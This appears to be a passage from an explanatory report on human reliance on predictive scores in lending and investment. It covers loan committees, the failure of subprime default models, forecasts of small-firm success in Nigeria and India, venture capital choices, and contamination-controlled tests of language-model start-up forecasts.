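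The exact share is uncertain, because the two estimates are too close to distinguish statistically. The interim decision was also not binding, and a committee may find it easier to decide when it can change its mind a minute later. But committees that saw the score at the start also made more decisions, and few of the interim ones needed changing, so the freedom to revise cannot explain the whole effect.

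Paravisini and Schoar could not establish why expecting a score mattered. Nobody's pay depended on it. Committee members may have wanted to avoid looking careless when the score appeared, and a score could also discourage an officer from exaggerating a friend's prospects. Both motives would make people examine a file more carefully. Members may also have felt safer deciding a hard case if they could later cite the score in their defence, which could make them bolder without making them more accurate.

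The difference between applications with and without a score disappeared by the third month, because committees had started to decide more of the cases that had no score. Paravisini and Schoar think the committees had learned to work out the score from the file. They may also have become used to deciding cases instead of referring them. Either way, the control group no longer showed how committees would have behaved without the trial, so the average of 4.6 points probably understates the effect, which was about 8 points in the first month.

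The evidence that scores improved the loans is limited. In the experiment, 9.5% of loans in the control group were in default after a year, compared with about 9% in the other two groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that had no scores. Defaults were 1.2 points lower in the branches with scores and the return on loans was 1.5 points higher, but both estimates are only weakly significant. There is no sign, however, that committees ignored their soft information and made worse loans.

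The trial did not include deliberately wrong scores, so it cannot show how often committees would have followed one. It does show that adding a score doesn't always make people lazier, although the flight-simulator experiments might suggest that it does. The committees had to discuss each file with colleagues, and they had far more time than the students.

Who sees the score may matter as much as when. On *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu describes an experiment, which he and three colleagues were still writing up, on purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology company. When the company showed an AI system's recommendations to its buyers, the buyers relied on them too much, made less effort and bought at higher cost. When only the managers who reviewed the purchases saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder. Like BancaMia's committees, these buyers knew that someone would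 soon be able to compare their judgement with a figure.

Asking people to think before they see a score is not enough to make them use it well. Dreyfuss and Hoong showed specialists the model's output before the application in a random tenth of cases and after it in the rest. They also varied whether specialists had to state an estimate before seeing the second piece of information. Neither change systematically affected the decisions. The order may have mattered less than it did in Colombia because these specialists had no colleagues to face and no manager who would see the result.

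### Outputs that look like finished decisions

All of these displays can lead a reader to mistake a model's output for an assessment of the borrower. Because a single number condenses a whole file, a reader can easily assume that it covers everything relevant and so not ask about last week's contract. The opposite mistake is to count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did.

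A pass-or-fail result looks more final because it corresponds to an action, but it hides how close the case was. In the earlier example, the signed contract made a firm with a 15% chance of default worth lending to. The same contract would reduce a 40% chance only to 25%, so the lender should still refuse. If the screen shows only "fail" for both firms, the lender cannot tell which one the contract makes worth lending to.

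The 50% pass mark helped Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists partly because they had no such contract to consider. A lender whose officers often learn new facts needs a display that identifies close cases. One compromise is a display with three categories. In the United States, the automated systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders, sort applications into groups such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The lender still has to check the borrower's documents and make the final decision. The category also affects how easily the lender can resell the loan, so a lender that follows it may be protecting its interests rather than deferring to the system.

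A written report can look even more complete than a score. At the Zhejiang lender that Chen and colleagues studied, the model's report includes complete loan terms, so an officer could approve it without adding anything. Officers still changed the reports often, perhaps partly because the company required interviews and written reasons. A lender that dropped those requirements would run a greater risk of officers passively approving what the model proposed.

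A credit memo written by a language model would also give reasons, in prose like an officer's. None of the experiments described here tested such a memo, so its effect has to be inferred from simpler displays. Wang and his co-authors' results suggest that a memo could make a contradiction between the reasons harder to notice. The shopkeeper's table clearly shows two reasons for approval and one against. A memo could put the same facts into a smooth sentence, such as "Income is steady and payments are punctual, but frequent changes of telephone number raise serious doubts about reliability." This reads like a considered judgement, and the officer may not think to ask about the telephone number. A bank could reduce this risk by printing the factors and their weights beside the text.

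Lu, Dhillon, Gao and Zhang tested what happens when applicants, rather than lenders, use language models. According to Lu's summary on *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model from none to 75%. When the share was between 15% and 30%, evaluators approved more of the good borrowers and defaults did not change. When it was between 60% and 75%, the applications became so alike in style that evaluators found it harder to tell good borrowers from bad. They put in less effort, became more cautious about approving loans, and approved a worse set of loans.

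Memos from a single language model might have a similar effect if they made every borrower's file read equally well. The comparison is loose, because an applicant writes to get a loan while a bank's memo is meant to inform, and the experiment was still under review. Still, it suggests that officers could read fluent, uniform text less carefully, even if they do not trust it more.

The instructions given with a recommendation may counteract some of this. In another microlending experiment that Lu summarises, also under review, he and his co-authors Ware, Raghu and Shao told evaluators that they, not the AI system, had primary authority over the decision. These evaluators processed the information more deeply, were more discerning about the recommendations and felt more responsible for the outcome. Their decisions were no worse, but Lu does not claim in his summary that they were better.

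## Subprime mortgages and the failure of default models

When lenders in a real market rely heavily on a score, they can make it less accurate, which does not happen in experiments on how lenders read scores. If lenders stop checking anything the score leaves out, different people get loans, and the past data behind the score no longer describe them. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that this happened to American subprime mortgages in the years before the financial crisis.

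### Why lenders stopped checking

Subprime lenders sold about 30% of their new mortgages through securitisation in 1997 and almost 85% by 2006. In securitisation, a company buys thousands of loans, pools them and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The investors see hard information, mainly the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). They cannot verify what a loan officer learned in an interview, so they will not pay more for a loan because of it.

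Suppose two people each apply for a $100,000 mortgage with a credit score of 600 and the same loan-to-value ratio. One works at a hospital, and the other at a factory that is likely to close. The FICO score, the standard American credit score, doesn't reflect this difference because it uses credit history but not income or assets. A lender could discover the difference by calling the employers. *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a University of Michigan press release about the study, gives job security and upcoming expenses as examples of what lenders can learn from personal contact.

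Suppose also that 80 of every 100 such applicants have secure jobs and a 10% chance of default, while the other 20 have a 50% chance. A repaid loan earns the lender $10,000, a default costs it $30,000, and checking one applicant's job costs $500. A loan then has an expected gain of $6,000 if the applicant's job is secure and an expected loss of $10,000 if it is not. A lender that keeps all its loans should pay for the check, because rejecting applicants with insecure jobs saves it an average of $2,000 per applicant checked.

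The calculation changes if the lender sells a random share of its loans to investors who assume it has checked. They pay what a loan with a 10% default risk is worth, so the lender gains $6,000 on every loan it sells, including those to factory workers.

| Share of loans sold | Lender's average result on a loan to someone with an insecure job |
|---|---|
| None | −$10,000 |
| 35% | −$4,400 |
| 70% | +$1,200 |

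The check is still worth its cost at 35%, roughly the average share for 1997 to 2000. At 70%, roughly the average from 2001, the lender profits from the factory worker's loan even if it knows about the factory, so it has no reason to spend $500 on the check.

Investors may realise this and pay less, but a lower price does not make the check worthwhile for the lender. If investors priced every loan at the whole group's 18% default rate, the lender would gain $2,800 on each loan it sold. The check would then save it about $200 per applicant, which is still less than $500. In Rajan and colleagues' model, which this example simplifies, lenders also stop collecting soft information once they sell a large enough share of their loans, even though investors are fully rational.

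A default model fitted to the earlier loans now underestimates defaults. When the lender checked, it made 80 loans per 100 applicants and 8 defaulted, a rate of 10%. Without the check, it makes 100 loans and 18 default, a rate of 18%. The model still predicts 10%, even though its inputs are correct and the applicants are no different from before. This is an example of what economists call the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data can break down when people's incentives change.

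### Predicting the loans of 2001 to 2006

To test the argument, Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to about 270,000 subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on loans issued from 2001 to 2006. The model estimated the chance of default within two years from the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and other recorded features of the loan. The table gives the results in the 2009 draft, with the predicted rate calculated from the actual rate and the average error.

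| Year of loan | Average credit score | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 639 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew from 4 percentage points to more than 25. Predicted defaults fell, probably in part because rising credit scores made borrowers look safer. Actual defaults also fell at first, but more slowly than the model predicted.

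The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among loans from 2006, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers whose scores were 70 points higher. This fits the theory. Lenders have little reason to investigate applicants whose recorded traits are excellent, so the checks they dropped would have mattered most for doubtful applicants.

Rajan and colleagues also compared loans with full documentation of income and assets to low-documentation loans, for which borrowers did not have to prove their income. Soft information should matter more when there are fewer documents. For this comparison, they refitted the model each year using all earlier loans. The model's errors were about the same for the two groups in 2001 and 2002, but by 2006 they were 20 percentage points for low-documentation loans and 10 points for fully documented loans.

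To check the method, the researchers used low-documentation loans from before 2000 to predict defaults on those issued in 1999 and 2000, when lenders still kept most of their loans. The average error was about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. The model therefore worked on new loans as long as the market stayed much the same.

Interest rates provide evidence that lenders had stopped using other information. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially a low one. Rajan and colleagues use this to argue against another explanation, that securitisation lowered lenders' funding costs and so let them accept riskier borrowers. If lenders had knowingly accepted a wider range of risks, they should have charged a wider range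 of rates.

All of this evidence is indirect, because researchers cannot observe what soft information lenders did or did not collect. The published version of the study, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), makes a broader claim about information that lenders did not report to investors. Some of that could have been hard information, such as a document in the lender's file that the investors' data had no field for.

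### House prices and other changes in the economy

Falling house prices explain only some of the model's errors. They cannot account for the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, because average American prices did not fall within two years of those loans. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known. When the model was refitted each year, adding this information reduced the average error from 8.3 to 4.9 percentage points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans. House prices therefore explain about two-fifths of the error for 2005 loans and three-fifths for 2006 loans. They may explain somewhat more, because state averages do not show how far prices fell in the worst-hit towns.

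In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) doubt that securitisation is the main cause. They used data on millions of mortgages of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016, including loans that banks kept. They fitted a separate model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in each of the other years.

The models predicted too few defaults in some years and too many in others. One fitted to home-purchase loans from 2006 predicted 37% fewer defaults than occurred among loans issued a year later. Another, fitted to 2007 loans, predicted more than four times the actual number of defaults for 2015. Kiefer and Mayock also tried random forests, which can capture much more complicated relationships, but these usually did worse.

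Better economic forecasts would not have solved the problem either. When Kiefer and Mayock gave their models the actual later figures for unemployment, mortgage rates and house prices, the model fitted to 2006 loans still predicted 12% too few defaults on home-purchase loans from 2007, and the model fitted to 2009 loans predicted 42% too many for 2015. By then, Rajan and colleagues' subject, securitisation without backing from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a government agency, had almost disappeared.

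Kiefer and Mayock argue instead that the same recorded trait carries a different risk of default under different economic conditions. Among home buyers who took out loans in 2007, those who made no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60% of the home's value. Among those who took out loans in 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. A borrower with no down payment soon owes more than the home is worth if prices fall, but can often sell and repay the loan if prices rise.

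Their results show that default models can fail without a boom in securitisation, but they do not rule out that securitisation contributed to the failures before 2007. A weaker economy does not readily explain why the errors were so much larger for low-documentation loans, unless those borrowers were more exposed to the downturn. Changes in lenders' behaviour may even have contributed to the later errors, because lenders became stricter after the crisis. If they checked applicants more carefully, people with the same recorded traits would have been safer than the 2009 loans implied.

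The two studies also address how much historical data a model needs. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer run of data can make matters worse by mixing periods in which lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mixture of good and bad years generally made the traditional models more stable, but did little for random forests. A model can learn about recessions from old data, but not about lending practices introduced later. Khoei's 2026 study of car loans found that automated approvals deteriorated relative to human ones when the economy changed during the pandemic.

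### The jump in defaults at a score of 620

A more detailed dispute concerns borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised against lending to anyone below that score. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, the two companies' research had found that such borrowers accounted for about half of defaults. A person with a score of 621 poses almost the same risk as one with 619, so a sharp difference between their loans must come from how lenders or investors treat them.

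*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) examined more than a million subprime home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, investors held more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often, by about half to one percentage point on an average default rate of 5%, although their borrowers had slightly better scores. Interest rates, loan sizes and other recorded features showed no similar jump at 620.

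Keys and colleagues conclude that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620, so lenders screened those applicants less carefully. As evidence, they cite laws against predatory lending that Georgia and New Jersey introduced in 2002 and 2003, which made subprime loans harder to securitise. The jumps in loan numbers and defaults at 620 both shrank while the states enforced the laws strictly, and returned after repeal.

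For loans with full documentation, the equivalent cut-off was 600. Investors held about twice as many loans just above it as just below it, but default rates on the two sides did not differ significantly. If the documents already contained most of what a lender could learn, a lender that skipped further checks would have missed little.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, trace the credit-score cut-offs to guidelines for lenders, not for the companies that securitise the loans. They also found that lenders changed how they screened applicants at such cut-offs even where the chance of securitisation stayed the same. Even a lender that kept every loan could have a good reason to use a cut-off. Extra checks cost about the same for every applicant but prevent fewer losses among people with better scores, so above some score they cost more than they save.

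In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman point out that the earlier study's data contained only securitised loans. Suppose 1,000 people apply at a score of 619 and another 1,000 at 621. The lender investigates the first group closely and approves 400, but gives the second group a routine check and approves 800. If it then sells three-quarters of the loans at each score, investors hold 300 loans at 619 and 600 at 621. Twice as many loans are securitised at 621, although a loan is equally likely to be sold at either score. The loans at 621 also default more often, because the lender checked those applicants less.

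This is a serious objection to using the jump to measure the effect of securitisation. It does not by itself explain why the jump shrank when the state laws made loans harder to sell, although those laws may have changed lenders' behaviour in other ways. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) used data that included loans banks had kept, and again found that securitisation affected the screening of low-documentation subprime loans.

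On both accounts, lenders checked applicants less carefully once they had passed the cut-off, which makes the default records on either side misleading. Borrowers at 619 might default less often than those at 621 because of the extra checks below 620. If a bank took their better record as a sign that the checks were unnecessary and dropped them, defaults would rise. A model fitted to approved loans has the same problem, because its data reflect how borrowers performed after whatever screening the lender did at the time.

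### Lost information without automation bias

This can happen without automation bias. In the example of the two applicants, the lender never collects evidence against the score because it would make the loan anyway, so it has none to overlook. Each lender may have responded sensibly to its own incentives while the market as a whole lost information that had once kept defaults down.

Automation bias is more plausible among investors. They could see that low-documentation loans had risen from 26% of new subprime loans in 2001 to 44% in 2006. This gave them reason to doubt a model fitted to earlier years. But Rajan and colleagues say it is hard to establish whether investors expected more defaults. Some may have followed the models uncritically, while others may have understood the risk and thought the price was fair.

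The distinction affects which remedies would help. Training a loan officer to question scores does little if the lender profits from approving the factory worker. In the example, the lender has a reason to check again only if it sells less than about 47% of its loans. Refitting the model helps once there are enough new defaults to learn from, but these can take two years to appear. Rajan and colleagues advise extra caution in the meantime.

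The change in interest rates was visible sooner. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 14% of the variation in rates for loans issued in 2000 and 32% for those issued in 2003. An investor could have measured this rise as soon as the loans were made. It would not have proved that lenders had stopped checking, because more informative credit scores could also have caused it, but the investor could then have examined a sample of the lenders' files.

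## Predicting which small firms will grow or fail

New and very small firms are hard to predict even in a stable market. Many lack the payment history that commercial failure scores use, and the best do many times better than the typical one. Field studies in Nigeria and India tested whether expert judges or a firm's neighbours could make up for the missing records, and their results were nearly opposite.

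### A business plan competition in Nigeria

In 2011 almost 24,000 Nigerians aged 40 or younger applied to YouWiN!, a competition for people who wanted to start or expand a business. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) uses the competition to compare the judges' scores, simple models designed by economists, and machine learning.

After an initial screening and a training course, 4,517 applicants submitted business plans. Judges scored the plans to select 2,400 semi-finalists, of whom 1,200 won grants averaging almost $50,000. The organisers chose 480 winners by score and drew the other 720 at random. Three years later, researchers recorded survival, employment, sales and profits for the businesses of more than 1,050 winners and a similar number of applicants who had not won. About 94% of the winners were in business, compared with 58% of the others. Because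 the grants had helped firms survive and grow, McKenzie and Sansone analysed the two groups separately.

The 20 judges were business experts who knew local conditions. The plans were anonymous and averaged 13,000 words, and the judges spent 30 to 45 minutes marking each one on ten criteria. An outside team re-marked 204 of the plans, and its average was within 0.4 points out of 100 of the judges' average. The judges were therefore neither too harsh nor too lenient overall, although two markers could still rank the plans differently.

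The total scores did not predict survival, sales or profits in either group. Winners with higher scores employed more people, but this link weakened once the researchers allowed for the larger grants these firms had received. One of the ten criteria, the applicant's ability to manage, predicted all four outcomes among non-winners but none among winners.

The economists' models used a short list of traits, such as age, gender, ability and type of business. The machine-learning methods could use any of 566 predictors. McKenzie and Sansone fitted every method to 80% of the firms and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often each correctly predicted whether a non-winner would be in business.

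| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predicting that every applicant will be in business | 58.8% |
| Judges' total score | 58.8% |
| Two simple models designed by economists | 63.9% and 67.1% |
| One test of abstract reasoning | 67.1% |
| Three machine-learning methods | 60.2% to 66.2% |

The comparison covered only 216 firms, so the reasoning test's lead over the judges amounts to 18 firms. Applicants took the reasoning test in a later survey, so the comparison relies on the assumption that their ability had not changed since they applied. An investor would have to give applicants the test before deciding.

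All the methods did worse at predicting how large or profitable a firm would become. The best explained about 13% of the variation in profits among non-winners and 3% among winners. For employment, the best figures were 11% among non-winners and 15% among winners. Machine learning mostly selected traits similar to those the economists had chosen, which may be why it added so little.

The judges could not see applicants' age or gender, but McKenzie and Sansone found that models without this information still did better than the judges. The initial screening may have made the task harder by removing many of the weakest applicants. In a smaller competition in Ghana, Marcel Fafchamps and Christopher Woodruff found that judges' scores and survey answers each helped to predict growth. The Ghanaian firms had been trading for nine years on average, while most of the Nigerian applicants were proposing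 new firms.

### Why a low prediction is weak evidence

Suppose a model explains 10% of the variation in firms' profits, close to the best result for the Nigerian non-winners. A firm with a lower predicted profit than 90% of firms still has about a one in three chance of earning more than the median firm, so the prediction is a weaker warning than an investor might think.

The calculation assumes that predicted and actual profits both follow a bell curve. The correlation between them is √0.10, or 0.32. A firm at the 10th percentile of predictions is 1.28 standard deviations below the average prediction, so its expected profit is 0.32 × 1.28, or 0.41, standard deviations below average. Actual profits for such firms vary around that expectation with a smaller standard deviation of √0.90, or 0.95. The median profit for all firms is 0.41 / 0.95, or 0.43, of these smaller standard deviations above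 the expected profit, so about 34% of firms at the 10th percentile of predictions exceed the median.

| Variation the model explains | Chance that a firm at the 10th percentile of predictions beats the median |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 3% | 41% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |

Real profits are more lopsided than a bell curve, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why new information should count for more when the model is weak. Suppose the investor learns a fact about a firm that is unrelated to anything in the model and twice as common among firms in the top half as in the bottom half. This doubles the odds that the firm is in the top half. A 34% chance rises to about 50%, which cancels the model's warning, while a 10% chance rises only to 18%.

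Even when a model is weak, the investor still needs such a fact to justify an override. Much of the unexplained variation may come from events nobody could have foreseen, such as a flood or a customer's bankruptcy. The Nigerian judges had a long document about every firm and did no better than the models.

Weak predictions can still pay off across many investments. McKenzie and Sansone calculated the combined profits of the 21 non-winning firms in the test group that each method rated highest. Firms chosen at random would have earned 2.0 million naira a month, those chosen by the judges' scores 4.9 million and those chosen by the best machine-learning method 7.7 million. But among winners, the firms the judges scored highest earned slightly less than a random selection. With so few firms in each selection, one or two very profitable businesses could change how the methods ranked, and the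 margins of error overlapped.

### Neighbours' rankings in Maharashtra

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, used the judgements of people who knew one another personally, whereas the Nigerian judges knew the applicants only on paper. The researchers recruited 1,345 owners of tiny businesses in Amravati, a city in the Indian state of Maharashtra. The owners included tailors, food sellers and grocers, and none had permanent employees.

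The researchers put the owners into groups of about five near neighbours. Each owner ranked the group's members, including themselves, by marginal return to capital, defined as the extra monthly profit that a $100 grant would bring. The researchers used videos and quizzes to make sure owners understood how this differed from total profit. They then gave $100 each to a randomly chosen third of the owners and compared their later profits with those of owners who received nothing.

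The $100 grant raised monthly profits by an average of $9.40, or 9.4% of its value. For owners whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third, the estimated monthly gain was between 24% and 30% of the grant. According to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*, business growth would have more than tripled if the rankings, rather than a lottery, had determined who received the grants.

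In their 2020 draft, Hussam, Rigol and Roth checked whether neighbours' rankings reflected only traits that any survey could record. They adjusted for a wide range of facts about the owners and their businesses, which predicted returns well, unlike in Nigeria. Among owners with the same recorded traits, those ranked in the top third had monthly returns 18 to 36 percentage points higher than those in the bottom third. Even the low end of this wide range supports the conclusion that neighbours had local knowledge that was missing from the data.

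People reported that knowledge less honestly when their answers could affect who received money. Half of the groups heard that their answers were only for research, and the other half heard that their answers would help allocate the grants. In the second half, the correlation between people's reports and the true outcomes was 30% to 34% lower. Because explained variation is the square of the correlation, their reports explained only about half as much of the variation in outcomes as those in the first half. Owners favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends.

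Hussam and colleagues also tested ways to restore accuracy. They paid some people according to a formula that scored each answer against the answers of others in the study, so the payments did not have to wait for the outcomes. The payments made reports about other people substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism towards family and friends, but did little to improve what people said about themselves. Having people give their rankings in front of their neighbours improved accuracy when nothing was at stake but had no effect when grants were, though this difference may have been due to chance.

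These tests covered questions about profits, income and assets. Whenever owners ranked returns to the grant, they had nothing at stake and were not paid for accuracy. The estimate that the rankings would have tripled growth therefore depends on answers given in the most favourable conditions. A funder who announced that rankings would decide the grants could expect less accurate answers.

Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error that affected estimates in one of the main tables. The findings are therefore unlikely to result from a mistake in the calculations, but neighbours elsewhere may not know as much about one another. Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026), in *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes*, report early evidence from Ghana that entrepreneurs who meet through such programmes also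 learn useful things about their peers.

### Doing well and gaining from capital

The judges in Nigeria assessed which firms were most likely to succeed, while the neighbours in Amravati, India, were mainly asked to predict who would gain most from a grant.

| | Monthly profit without a grant | Monthly profit with a $100 grant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer with a full shop | $200 | $205 | $5 |
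| Tailor who needs a second sewing machine | $60 | $90 | $30 |

A perfect forecast of profit would rank the grocer first, with or without the grant, but a charity that wants its money to create as much growth as possible should choose the tailor. For a lender that offered each of them $100 in return for six monthly payments of $18, the grocer would be the safer borrower, because the payments would take less than a tenth of the shop's profit. But the loan would make the grocer worse off, since it would cost $18 a month and bring in $5.

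A firm's gain from funding is harder to predict than its profits because nobody can observe the same firm with and without the money. Researchers have to compare similar firms and, ideally, decide at random which ones receive the money. The Nigerian lottery also allowed this comparison, and the judges' scores did not identify the firms that gained most over three years.

Neither study had judges and neighbours assess the same firms, so the two studies do not show that neighbours are better forecasters than experts. The neighbours were judging existing businesses that they saw almost daily, while the judges were reading anonymous plans for firms that mostly did not exist yet. Recorded facts also predicted more in Amravati than in Nigeria, which suggests that the Indian task was easier in some respects.

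### Predictably poor venture investments

Diag Davenport found that a model could have improved many venture capitalists' decisions, even though these investors usually meet the founders and study the business before buying a stake in a young company. He compared early-stage investors' choices with an algorithm's predictions for more than 16,000 start-ups that had received over $9 billion. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022), about half of the investments were predictably bad, meaning that the facts available at the time implied a lower return than investors could easily have earned elsewhere. He estimates the cost at 10 percentage points of return, or more than $900 million, and suggests that investors gave too much weight to founders' backgrounds.

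Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments* reports that the start-ups had all attended one of 100 leading accelerators or incubators, programmes that help launch new companies. LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?* adds that Davenport trained the algorithm on start-ups from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on those from 2014 to 2016. The alternative investment was the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

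His finding is compatible with the Nigerian one, because a group of investments can be predictably poor even if nobody can predict how each will turn out. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 start-ups. Five return $20 million each and the rest return nothing, so the investor gets back $100 million. If the same money would have grown to $150 million in the index, the group was a bad choice, even though no one could have named the five successes in advance.

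A single company can reverse such a verdict. If one of the five in the same example had returned $80 million, the group would have returned $160 million and beaten the index. Davenport's paper dates from 2022, when the youngest start-ups in his test were about six years old, so some of the largest successes may not yet have appeared.

### Firms that investors turned away

Most data on start-ups include outcomes only for firms that received money, so a model trained on them can be wrong about the rest. Suppose a fund backs graduates of famous universities after one meeting, but backs other founders only if they have already signed a large customer. Of the founders it funds, 10 of the 100 graduates succeed, as do 4 of the 20 others.

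A model with no record of the customers would predict a 20% success rate for founders from outside the famous universities and 10% for founders from within them. If the fund followed the model and backed founders from outside without asking about customers, their success rate might fall to 5%. The mortgage records on either side of a credit score of 620 had the same flaw.

Comparing investments with a share index avoids part of this problem, because the index's returns are public. Davenport's method can therefore show that investors should have avoided certain start-ups, but it is less useful for identifying which rejected ones they should have backed.

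Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, came closer to answering that question. Using a model and French administrative data, which cover companies with and without venture capital, they found that investors backed some companies that were predictably poor and passed over others that were predictably good. Investors favoured men, graduates of elite schools and founders based in Paris. Such founders did succeed more often, but not by as much as the investors' choices implied. The investors gave too much weight to traits that were predictive, much as the Chinese loan officers overreacted to a striking figure in an applicant's accounts.

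Even these data cannot show how a rejected company would have performed with an investor's money and advice. *DIALECTIC* (2026), which presents an AI system for evaluating start-ups, acknowledges that tests on past data cannot measure an investor's effect on a company's success. If that effect is large, some rejected companies that failed might have survived with backing, and some successful funded companies survived because of it.

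Other work suggests that models can help venture capital investors, at least with familiar kinds of company. Bissoto (2024) found gains from machine learning that remained after checks for selection bias, and attributed them partly to complex patterns that simpler models miss. Bissoto also reported that some investors already use these methods, which may have made start-ups' success less predictable in recent years. Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, found that venture capitalists who adopted data tools became better at screening start-ups similar to those in past data. They also shifted their investments towards such start-ups and became less likely to fund the innovative ones that achieve rare, major success. A fund that depends on a few very large successes could therefore improve most of its decisions and still lose money as a result of the change.

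### Testing language models without revealing the outcome

A language model's training text may include news of a company's sale or collapse, so when researchers ask it to predict the fate of a start-up from 2012, a correct answer could come from that news. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured this effect with questions that contained only a firm's name, its stock-market symbol and a date. The model often gave a definite answer about what had happened to the firm when the date fell within the years covered by its training data, but did so far less often for later dates.

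In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent recall by disguising the founders. They assembled profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies from 2010 to 2018, using only education and work history from before each company began. They removed names, places and dates, and replaced each university with its rank. A founder counted as successful if the company was sold or went public for more than $500 million, or raised more than that amount.

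To test the disguise, the researchers asked other AI systems to identify 300 of the successful founders. A model with web access identified 77% of them before the disguise and 15% after it. For a model without web access, the share fell from 17% to 1%. The disguise also reduced the share of successes among the founders picked by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from 46% with the less disguised profiles to 29% with the final version. Some of that drop could reflect the loss of useful detail, but Chen, Ternasky and colleagues suspect that more of it came from GPT-4o being less able to recall who the founders were.

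The 29% overstates GPT-4o's advantage over leading venture capital firms, whose success rate is given as 5.6%, because 9% of the founders in the test were successes, compared with 1.9% in the market. The odds of success in the test were 0.099 for all founders and 0.41 for those GPT-4o selected, about four times as high. Applying the same increase to the market's odds of 0.019 gives a success rate of about 7.4%, only slightly better than the leading firms' rate.

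Even that comparison is rough, because investors can back only the founders who come to them and accept their offer, while the model could choose from the whole list. All the companies in the test had also raised money, so the test cannot show how the model would assess founders whom everyone had turned down. The researchers counted a company that sold for $100 million as neither a success nor a failure, and leaving out such middling results may have made successes and failures easier to tell apart.

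Later tests take similar precautions without removing the risk. *PHBench* (2026) asks models to predict which companies will raise a large early funding round after launching a product on the website Product Hunt. It rounds vote and comment counts so that a model cannot use them to recognise a launch. *DIALECTIC* limits its system to information from before a cut-off date, but its developers warn that the language model they used for comparison may have learned about the companies in training. Their figures for real venture capitalists are based on only six investments.

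The surest way to rule out recall is to forecast before anyone knows the outcome. The draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) did this with 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in late 2025. All the projects launched after the models' training ended, and the researchers published the forecasts before the fundraising closed. Language models and 346 managers compared the projects in pairs and predicted which would raise more, while three investors with business-school training ranked all 30. All of them worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

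| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The gap between the best model and the best investor could be due to chance (*p* = 0.063), and choosing the best of about 20 models after the results are known overstates its performance. In a second set of 26 projects, the correlations were somewhat lower, although several of the same models were among the strongest. Averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's alone.

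The managers did much better on a measure closer to an investor's profit. Their five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's favourites. Much of this is due to one project that raised $482,000, about 41% of the top five's total. Anyone who left it out could score at most about 59%. Csaszar and colleagues rightly point out that a forecaster can misjudge many mediocre projects and still invest well by recognising the best.

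People and models had only the summaries, so neither could draw on local knowledge by telephoning a founder or asking a neighbour. The researchers measured the money that each project raised, not whether the company survived or delivered its product. The test was practical because Kickstarter projects close within weeks. The companies in *VCBench* typically needed 8 to 12 years to show whether they had succeeded, so newer models would have replaced the one that made the forecast long before a similar test of them ended.

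## Who has the final say when a forecast guides an investment

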